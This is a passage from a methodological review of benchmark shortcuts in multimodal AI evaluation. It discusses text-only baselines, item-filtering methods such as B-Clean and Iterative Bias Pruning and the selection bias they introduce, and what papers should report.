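| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |

Every model did worst on the questions written from the image alone. According to the paper, open models fell furthest, but the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored highest of the eleven on these questions.

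Much of the drop probably has a cause other than the loss of points that models had been getting from the text. Singla and colleagues also ran six of the open models without the images, and these scored only 5–9% on the original questions. One of the six, Phi-4 Multimodal, lost 39.8 points between the original questions and those written from the image alone, so the text by itself could account for at most about 9 of those points. The wording might have helped more in combination with the image.

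The new questions are harder. Claude rated the difficulty of those written from the image alone at 4.07 out of 5 on average, compared with about 2.5 for the originals. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers to the questions it wrote from the image alone, and 12–22% for the other three sets. The researchers scored the models against the corrected answers, so Gemini's mistakes don't explain the drop, but they are another sign that the questions are hard. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the drop is only suggestive and rely mainly on the run without images.

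That run is good evidence that these six models need the images. The paper also concludes that nobody could answer the questions from the text. This again reads too much into a low baseline, because the researchers didn't train a text-only model on the questions or run the larger models without the images.

A better-controlled version of the experiment would use questions of similar difficulty with the same answer. For a picture of a red fire engine, researchers could ask for the color of "the fire engine" or of "the vehicle on the left". If a model scores higher with the first wording, the difference may come from a learned association between fire engines and the color red. Replacing the picture with one of a yellow fire engine would show whether the model's answer depends on the picture.

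### Combining the baseline and the swap

The table shows what researchers can conclude from a text-only baseline and an opposite-label swap together. The conclusions apply when the full model scores well above chance on the original items. For a text task, the swap edits the premise or passage so that the correct answer changes.

| Baseline | Full model's answers after the swap | Permitted conclusion |
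|---|---|---|
| High | Follow the new label | The benchmark doesn't require the signal for many of its points, but the model uses it on the items tested. |
| High | Stay the same | The model's answers on these items don't depend on the signal, so its score is not evidence of the intended skill. |
| High | Change without following the label | The model reacts to the signal but doesn't get the answer from it. |
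| Near chance | Follow the new label | The model uses something that goes with the label. Showing that it is the right thing takes matched replacements or a test that covers the relevant region. |
| Near chance | Stay the same | The model is getting its answers from the text, so the baseline missed a shortcut. |
| Near chance | Change without following the label | The model may be combining the signal with the wording, as in the example with two hospitals. |

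## Repairing a benchmark that text alone can solve

When a text-only baseline scores high, designers can change the benchmark or change how they report its scores. Each option has a cost.

| Repair | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete items that text can solve | Lowers the text-only score quickly | Loses items, changes the mix of questions and can bias the remaining scores |
| Rewrite the options | Removes cues such as length | Needs expert checking and can create new cues or a second correct answer |
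| Balance the answers | Makes the most frequent answer a poor guess | Makes the test less like real use |
| Pair each question with two images that need different answers | Limits what any text-only model can score | Needs suitable images, which may not exist |
| Keep the items and report the gap | Loses nothing | The main score still includes points that don't need the image |

### Deleting items in rounds

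Brown and colleagues propose a method called Iterative Bias Pruning. It works as follows:

1. Give every item a score for how well a text-only baseline predicts its answer, using cross-validation as in their Test-set Stress-Test.
2. Stop if no item scores above a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, remove a batch of the highest-scoring items.
4. Retrain the baseline on the remaining items and score them again.
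5. Repeat until the number of removed items reaches a chosen limit.

Retraining matters because deleting items can create new patterns. Suppose that of 100 counting questions, 60 have the answer "2", 25 have "3" and 15 have "4". Always guessing "2" scores 60%. If designers delete all 60 of those items at once, always guessing "3" scores 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, so the benchmark becomes slightly easier to guess. Removing a smaller batch and checking again would avoid this.

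Brown and colleagues tested the method on VSI-Bench with the video model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 similar questions. They measured the gap between the model's scores with and without the video, and compared each repair with deleting the same number of items at random.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Items | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| Random deletion | about 2,360 | 12.2–12.4 |
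| Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type | about 2,360 | 14.1–14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 |

The hand-written filters did best, and the researchers used them to make the version they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased. The first version of their paper said that Iterative Bias Pruning produced this set, but the revised version corrects this. The filters use statistics about the answers, for example to drop questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their category. When the researchers used the automated method without separating the question types, the gap was 12.4 after they removed 1,000 items.

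On the debiased set, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. Shortcuts remain, because fine-tuning on similar questions still raises the model's score without the video by 11.7 points, from 20.3 to 32.0.

The benefit also varies between models and is largest for those that had already learned the patterns. The gap grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning. Among the five models that had scored lowest without the video, it grew by at most 2.2 points and shrank slightly for one.

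The filters removed 54% of the items. They deleted 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction, leaving 54, but only 2.3% of the easy ones. A model can therefore score differently on the debiased set simply because the mix of questions has changed, so Brown and colleagues release it as a separate benchmark. They haven't rerun their stress test on it, so it may contain new patterns that the deletions created.

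Different baselines also select different items, so there is no single correct set to delete. The researchers used a random forest to pick 1,000 questions to remove and a language model to pick 200, but only 68 were on both lists. Two random lists of those sizes would share about 39. Part of the difference may come from the ranking method, since the researchers ranked the language model's items by how much fine-tuning had helped.

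### Removing every item that a model answers blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter method, B-Clean, for comparing a particular group of models on an existing benchmark. Each model first answers every item without the image. The researchers then delete every item that at least one model got right and test all the models, with images, on the remaining items. They can also train a text-only model on the deleted items and remove any remaining items that it can answer.

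They applied the method, without the optional step, to three benchmarks. The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Items kept | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

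GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro after cleaning. Asadi and colleagues take this as evidence that shortcuts had inflated some of the original rankings. But on the cleaned sets, the two models differ by only about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, so the new order could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro, which is stronger evidence that cleaning affects models differently.

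MicroVQA's questions about microscope images have up to five options, so guessing should get at least 20% right, or 48 of the 240 remaining items. GPT-5.1 got about 37 right with the images. Bad luck could explain some of the shortfall, but a model that previously scored 61.5% should not do worse than guessing unless the method selects items that the model is likely to get wrong.

B-Clean also discards items on which the image may have helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA items correctly with the images, and B-Clean deleted about 604 of these. GPT-5.1 answered only 456 items correctly without the images, so it got at least 148 of the deleted items right only with the image. B-Clean removed each one because one of the Gemini models had answered it correctly without the image.

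### Why filtering pushes scores down

To see how this bias arises, suppose a benchmark has 500 items with five options each, and the text gives no clue to any answer. Models A and B can each read the image well enough to answer 40% of the items. On the rest, each model gives the answer it would have given without the image, which is right a fifth of the time. With images, each model gets 200 items right by reading the image and 60 of the other 300 by luck, so both score 52%.

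Now the researchers remove the 100 items that model A answered correctly without the image. Of the remaining 400, each model can read the image on 160. On the other 240, model A repeats the answer it gave without the image, which is wrong on every remaining item. Model B's guesses are unrelated to model A's, so it still gets a fifth of the 240 right.

| Correct answers with images | All 500 items | The 400 items that remain |
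|---|---|---|
| Model A (used in the filter) | 260 (52%) | 160 (40%) |
| Model B (not used in the filter) | 260 (52%) | 208 (52%) |

The two models are equally good at reading images, but model B now appears to be 12 points better. If model A couldn't read images at all, it would score 0% on the remaining items instead of the 20% expected by chance. Chance is therefore no longer a sensible minimum for a model used in the filtering.

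If the researchers filter with both models, 320 items remain and both models score 40%. The comparison between the two is fair again, but an equally good third model left out of the filter would score 52%. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing models this way, and say that B-Clean scores are meaningful only relative to the other models used for cleaning. The bias is smaller when a model's guesses change from one run to the next, because the model then gets some of the remaining items right by luck.

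The same kind of selection may explain a result from Wang and colleagues' medical benchmark. They kept 1,000 of 4,432 candidate items, using scores for difficulty and dependence on the image as well as filters and edits for known shortcuts. On the items they kept, models scored 5.21% from the question and options alone. Guessing would score about 20% or more, so the text must often lead these models to a wrong answer. The low score shows that the selection favored misleading items, but the text may still contain a useful pattern.

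With the image as well, the models scored 26.59%, but they scored slightly higher, 28.47%, when the researchers left out the question. In the original six datasets, adding the question to the image and options had raised scores by about 19 points. We would expect the question to lower scores if the selection kept items whose wording misleads models. Wang and colleagues used a model to check 300 wrong answers for this, and it flagged the question as contributing to the error in 32 of them. They conclude that misleading wording is only part of the explanation.

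Selecting hard items also concentrates mistakes in the benchmark, because an item with the wrong answer in its key passes the filter when good models keep getting it "wrong". When medical experts examined a separate sample of 70 errors, the most common cause was a problem with the item or its data (29 errors). Someone therefore needs to check the items that pass the filter by hand. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark assembled from 18 others, includes a review step for faulty items after its filters.

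### Filters that depend less on luck

Even if the text contained no clues to the answers, three models guessing at random would lead B-Clean to delete 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of four-option items and 49% of five-option items. The deletion of about three quarters of the items in the real benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of such clues than it seems.

Other filters use several models. *MMGist* averages the blind accuracy of five models on each item and deletes the item if the average is above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7% of the pool. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asked four text-only models each question ten times and deleted a question if at least three of the models each answered it correctly more than five times.

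The table compares the three rules on four-option items whose text gives no clues. We assume that each model picks an option at random, independently of the other models, and gives the same answer every time.

| Rule | Items deleted by luck |
|---|---|
| Any of three models is right (B-Clean) | 58% |
| At least three of five models are right (MMGist) | 10% |
| At least three of four models are right (MMMU-Pro) | 5% |

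If a model's guesses change between attempts, asking it ten times reduces the last figure to almost zero. Repetition doesn't help when a model always makes the same guess, which is why the rule also requires several models. Real models often favor the same answers, so their lucky guesses will coincide more often than assumed in the table.

A lenient rule also leaves more of the real shortcuts in the benchmark. An item stays in MMMU-Pro even if two of the four models answer it correctly every time. In Asadi and colleagues' four-option test, GPT-5.1 could still answer 829 of the 1,730 items (47.9%) without images. Random guessing scores 24.9% on that version of MMMU-Pro, so GPT-5.1 scored 23 points above chance. Using the 12.8% chance rate from the version with up to ten options would overstate that margin as 35 points.

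If GPT-5.1 either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew about 530 and guessed about 300 more correctly. B-Clean deletes all 829 questions that GPT-5.1 got right. The 530 are also an example of how a filter can become outdated. Yue and colleagues used open models from 2024, and a newer model may know more of the subject matter or have seen the questions during training.

A better approach is to filter with models that nobody plans to compare on the benchmark. Researchers can run each model several times without the image and delete only the items that several models consistently answer correctly. They should then measure the text-only score with models that weren't used for filtering. An untrained model should score near chance on the cleaned set. A score well above chance means that shortcuts remain, and one far below it suggests that the filter kept items that mislead the models.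 Using separate models reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

When researchers must filter with the models they are evaluating, they can use some blind runs for filtering and others for reporting. This removes the part of the bias that comes from random variation between runs. It doesn't remove the bias from guesses that a model repeats every time, so they should also report scores on the full benchmark.

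### Rewriting the options

Deleting items wastes expert work. For *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 biology experts, who spent 30 to 40 minutes writing each question. The 802 items that B-Clean removed therefore took more than 400 hours to write. If the problem is in the answer options, rewriting them can save the question and the image.

Burgess and colleagues repaired their benchmark before releasing it. When they had a language model turn the experts' long answers into multiple-choice options, GPT-4o scored 93% without the images. Many wrong options were vague or easy to rule out with general knowledge of biology. The researchers therefore built RefineBot, a system that rewrites questions to remove such shortcuts. In the blind run for B-Clean, GPT-5.1, a newer model, scored 44% on the released version, still more than twice the 20% expected from guessing among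 five options.

Edits need careful limits, particularly in medicine, where a small change can make a wrong option correct. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to make the smallest change that would remove the cue, keep the correct answer the same, and leave the item alone if no safe change was possible. Experts reviewed a sample of 150 edited items. They judged 142 medically valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. The edits fully removed or clearly reduced the cue in 91 cases, partly reduced it in 57 and failed in two.

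Adding wrong options makes lucky guesses rarer. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of options from four to ten, GPT-4o's score with images fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. Much of this drop reflects fewer lucky guesses, since the score corrected for chance falls less, from about 53% to 47%. The added options can also introduce new cues, as the options-only results on MMMU-Pro suggested.

New options can also be correct by accident. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes a similar expansion from four to ten options, in which checks found at least 1,953 supposedly wrong options that were, or could be, correct. A model that chose one of these would unfairly lose a point.

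Benchmark designers can also remove the options and have the model write its own answer. *See2Think* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, converts multiple-choice items this way and checks that each new question has only one correct answer. This eliminates cues in the options, but not patterns in the answers. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a text-only model raised its VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points on multiple-choice questions and by 21.9 points on questions with numerical answers.

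*See2Think* also uses a stricter test of whether an item needs the image. One model writes a detailed caption after seeing the image and the question, and another tries to answer five times from the question and the caption. An item can fail this test even if its question contains no clues to the answer, because a good description of the image may be enough. The test suits a claim that a model must inspect the image itself, but it is too strict for a claim that the model merely gets information from the image.

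### Balancing answers and pairing images

Designers can remove the simplest patterns by collecting or choosing items so that every answer is equally common. The answers need to be balanced for each kind of question and object, not just overall. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. Even if "the first object" and "the second object" were each correct half of the time, a model could still score well on these questions by choosing the books and avoiding the bookcase.

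Sometimes a benchmark can't be balanced without making it unrealistic. Real dishwashers, for example, are nearly all the same size, so a balanced set would need unusual ones. Brown and colleagues suggest either choosing objects with more varied sizes or dropping the questions about objects that hardly vary. Scores on such a set better reflect whether a model can measure what it sees, though they are a weaker guide to its accuracy in an ordinary kitchen.

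Pairing goes further by asking the same question about two images with different correct answers. For example, a benchmark might ask "Is the lamp to the left of the sofa?" about one photograph where it is and another where it isn't. Brown and colleagues note that VQA v2, an influential benchmark from 2017, uses complementary images in this way.

The advantage is that no text-only model can do well, however much it trains. It receives the same text both times, so it can't tell which answer goes with which image. Suppose it gives one correct answer with probability p and the other with probability q. Since p + q can't be more than 1:

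average accuracy = (p + q) / 2 ≤ 50%

chance of getting both right = p × q ≤ 25%

With four options, guessing scores 25%, but a text-only model could still reach 50% by learning which two answers are plausible. Giving credit only when both answers in a pair are right makes the test stricter, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same text scores zero. A model that guesses independently among the four options scores about 6%.

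Researchers have to keep paired items in the same fold when they train a text-only baseline. Otherwise, the baseline can score below chance, as in Kirin's study of paired replies, and the benchmark would look harder to solve from text alone than it is.

The limits above apply only to text, so pairs don't rule out shortcuts in the images, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, unless the two images also match in those respects. Pairs can also be hard to collect. A radiology benchmark might need another patient with a similar X-ray but without the finding, and a question about a particular historical photograph may have no suitable second image.

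### Keeping the items

Some items that text alone can solve are worth keeping, because text is one of the inputs the model should use. *Text Takes Over* (2025) examines two datasets for recognizing a speaker's intent, such as complaining or thanking, from words, voice and video. Using three models, the researchers judged that the words alone were enough to identify the intent in about 70% of the items in one dataset and 50% in the other. After they removed these items, every model scored lower.

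The remaining items are a better test of whether a model can use tone and facial expressions. But in ordinary conversation, people often say directly what they want, so the reduced dataset is a worse test of whether a model can understand speakers in general. To test general understanding, it is better to keep all the items and report scores with and without the voice and video.

Designers can also keep the full benchmark and mark a harder subset. Gururangan and colleagues did this for natural language inference, labeling test items easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got them right and hard if it got them wrong. Readers can then compare new results with old ones on the full set and check whether a model's advantage persists on the hard items. The hard subset still has the selection bias described above, because one classifier's errors determine which items are in it. A hypothesis-only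 model similar to that classifier would score below chance on it, even if the hypotheses contained patterns that a different model could learn.

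## Reporting the baseline, and why papers often leave it out

No published review appears to have counted how many benchmark papers report a text-only baseline. The evidence that many leave it out comes mostly from researchers who ran the missing baseline themselves and from reviews that counted related practices.

### How often the baseline is missing

*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) examined five datasets in which a model answers questions about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton noted that for many such datasets, neither the original paper nor later ones reported how well a model does without the question or without the passage. They therefore trained then-recent models on data in which either the questions or the passages were random. The table shows some of the results.

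| Score (%) | Full model | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What (news) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (news) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The fifth dataset, bAbI, has 20 tasks based on short generated stories. A model that saw only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of them, although 50% is easy to reach on the tasks with yes-or-no questions. On one task it scored 60%, compared with 39% for the full model.

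SQuAD and CNN seemed better built, though an unnatural test format may explain part of SQuAD's very low question-only score. SQuAD answers are phrases copied from the passage, so a model without the passage has nothing to copy. The researchers therefore had to hide the answers among random words.

A paper can include the baseline and still understate it. The original Children's Book Test paper reported question-only results for simple models but not for its best one. On questions where the missing word was a name, Kaushik and Lipton's question-only model beat 16 of the 19 results in that paper.

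In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) did the same for agents that move through simulated homes. They retrained published models with either the camera images or the language replaced by zeros. In one benchmark, an agent follows written directions through an unfamiliar house. The agent without vision reached the goal 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full model and 16.3% for the benchmark's own baseline, which walks a few steps in a random direction.

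That ranking depended on the training method. When the agents learned from their own moves instead of always being kept on the correct route, the full model scored 21.8% and the agent without vision scored 13.9%. On the question-answering benchmark EQA, a model that saw only the question scored 48.8%, compared with 19.8% for the majority baseline and 64.0% for the full model. On IQUAD V1, another question-answering benchmark, whose designers had randomized the scenes, the question-only model did no better than the majority baseline.

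Recent reviews of benchmark quality don't show how common the omission is now. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 32.4% included a human baseline and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, but the review questionnaire had no item on testing a model with part of the input removed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ask for baseline comparisons. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met all of their reporting criteria, which doesn't show how many lacked a baseline.

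The nearest count covers medical prediction models that combine several kinds of data, such as scans and lab results. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, checked whether 177 studies had also trained a separate model on each data source. In an older group of studies, 69.1% had, compared with an estimated 46.0% of those from 2025–2026. The share among all such studies is probably lower, because Feng excluded studies that didn't compare their combined model with at least one simpler model.

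### Differences between fields

Blind runs seem to be common for image benchmarks. Brown and colleagues call them "a common sanity check", and Burgess and colleagues describe them similarly. These are researchers' impressions, but recent examples are easy to find. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, reports one run without the images and another without the questions. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) compares 28 models with and without images on the same 1,116 questions. None of these runs is a trained text-only baseline.

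Practice is more mixed in studies of hidden states. Li and colleagues say these studies typically report how well errors can be detected from hidden states alone, and often compare the results only with simple alternatives.

Some recent studies do report the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both the majority baseline and a text classifier, and it reports the margin over the stronger of the two throughout. The margin uses the probe's peak accuracy, which is partly due to luck if researchers use the test data to pick the best of many layers.

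*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which kinds of capability a request needs, and compares them with three text classifiers. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, and the best text classifier was right 62% of the time. This is good evidence that the probes don't rely only on the misleading words. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary requests, where the wording would help the text classifiers.

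*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a result that weakens its own argument. Hidden states raised AUROC by only 0.014, with a confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.050, over a baseline that included question difficulty and a classifier given the same words as the probe.

### Possible reasons for leaving it out

**Researchers treat chance as the lowest meaningful score.** This explanation has good support. Thomason and colleagues observed that papers often used random or majority baselines where a model with one input removed would have been more informative. Quality standards can encourage this habit. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assesses benchmarks against 46 criteria. The design criteria cover human and random performance, but not the performance of a model with less input. The paper discusses whether a benchmark can be gamed, but doesn't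 include this in its scoring.

Chance can be a very poor baseline. In the airline section of τ-bench, where AI agents handle customers' requests, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes these by leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scores 35%. On AI2D, a set of four-option questions about science diagrams, *MMGist* reports a text-only accuracy of 66.7%. A model that scored 80% would be 55 points above chance but only about 13 above the text-only score.

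**Some papers compare a new system only with earlier systems, not with the same system given less of the input.** Kaushik and Lipton describe papers that credit an improvement to better matching of questions with passages. Without a passage-only run, readers can't tell whether the new model just got better at guessing from the passage alone. The evidence comes from a few datasets and papers, so it is unclear how widespread this habit is.

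**A high baseline makes the paper less impressive.** Kaushik and Lipton suspected that conferences are more likely to accept a dataset paper if it omits unfavorable results, but they called this speculation. Feng's audit shows how authors could benefit from an omission. In 78 studies that tested every data source separately, combining the sources raised AUROC by an average of 0.046 over the best single source. If each study had left out its best single-source model, the average gain would have appeared to be 0.108.

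This doesn't show that authors leave models out for that reason. If they were hiding unflattering comparisons, we might expect gains reported in abstracts to be larger than those reported only in the full text. Feng found no such difference, although the estimate was imprecise.

Some authors publish unflattering baselines. *NepOOC-M* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for detecting captions that misrepresent an image, reports that one of its models scored 94.0% from the caption alone and 93.3% from the caption and image together. Burgess and colleagues published the scores their models got without images, then argued that their benchmark still tests vision. One argument was that these scores are informative only about the easier questions, since models fail about half of the questions even with the image. That is a fair point about the hard questions, but correct answers given without the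 image still aren't evidence of vision.

**Reviewers don't ask for it.** The available evidence is indirect, and it suggests that reviewers often ask for extra experiments. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) studied reviews of about 22,800 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Nearly half of the submissions had a review that mentioned ablations, which are experiments that remove or change part of a method. In a sample of 50 papers whose reviewers had suggested specific ablations, 41 added them.

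Most of these requests were probably about parts of a model rather than its inputs, so we don't know how often reviewers ask for a text-only baseline. But the results suggest that many authors would add one if asked.

The work needed to build a strong baseline is now a weak excuse for leaving it out. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading science journals. Each script could run for at most 30 minutes, without a GPU or any pretrained model. The median baseline closed 95.5% of the gap between a trivial predictor and the paper's deep learning model, and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat that model.

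These baselines were simpler models with the same inputs, not models with an input removed. Claude's instructions also often included the score the paper had reported. Still, the experiment shows that building a competitive baseline can take very little human time. Removing an input can be even easier when the researchers already have the training code. In 2018, Thomason and colleagues only had to replace an input with zeros and retrain.

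### When leaving it out is reasonable

A paper doesn't need a text-only baseline if the model is meant to answer from the text alone. In grade-school math problems with free-form answers, for example, the problem is the only input, so a text-only baseline would repeat the main test. This is true of many of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review, which is a good reason not to mark down every paper without the baseline.

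The exception doesn't cover multiple-choice items, which about 40% of those benchmarks included, or reading comprehension, where researchers can remove the passage.

A paper also doesn't need the baseline if it claims only that a model performs well in general, not that the model uses a particular input. Authors who leave the baseline out can explain why in a sentence, so readers know they considered it.

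### A reporting template

The meaning of a baseline score can depend on how missing replies are counted and whether both conditions use the same versions of the questions. In an exploratory test for *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 gave an empty reply to 78.9% of the questions without images and 38.4% of those with them. Only 805 questions had usable replies in both conditions, and they may not be typical of the rest. *Science Edge Evaluation* avoids this problem by keeping every question in the total and counting refusals and errors as wrong. It also reports that part of the average gap between its two conditions comes from differences in question versions.

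Prompts also vary. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* removes the image and leaves the prompt unchanged, while Burgess and colleagues tell the model to ignore any mention of an image and try its best. The experiments with GPT-5.1 showed that such differences can affect the score, so papers should print the exact prompt.

The table lists what to report. The example is an imaginary benchmark with 2,000 four-option questions about 500 street photographs, and **all of its numbers are invented**.

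| Field | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the score is meant to show | The model can get information from street photographs |
| Inputs withheld | What the baseline doesn't see, and what replaces it | The photograph, with nothing in its place |
| Baseline model and training | Model, size, training data and number of runs | An open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the benchmark's questions and options; one run |
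| Prompt and scoring | Exact wording, and the treatment of refusals and empty replies | "Answer with one letter." Refusals and empty replies count as wrong (12 items) |
| Split | Number of folds, and what stays together | Five folds, with all questions about a photograph in the same fold |
| Chance and majority scores | Both, with the majority score calculated per question type | 25.0% and 31.0% |
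| Baseline score | Score and 95% interval | 41.0% (38.4–43.6%), resampling whole photographs |
| Incremental gain | Gain when the same model also gets the signal, with its interval | 23.0 points (20.0–26.0), from 41.0% to 64.0% |
| Main result | Score of the model the paper is about | 68.0% |
| Per-item file | Each item's ID, group, fold and result in every condition | 680 items right both times, 600 only with the photograph, 140 only without it, 580 wrong both times |

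The imaginary paper could then report: "Without the photographs, our baseline scores 41.0%, which is 10 points more than always giving the most frequent answer. The photographs add 23 points." It should put the baseline in the same table as the main result, where readers will see it. The item file lets others recalculate the intervals and inspect the 140 questions that the model got right only without the photograph. If the test questions are private, the file can give their IDs without the text.

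The same template works for a study of hidden states, which are then the "inputs withheld." The authors should also say how they chose the layer.
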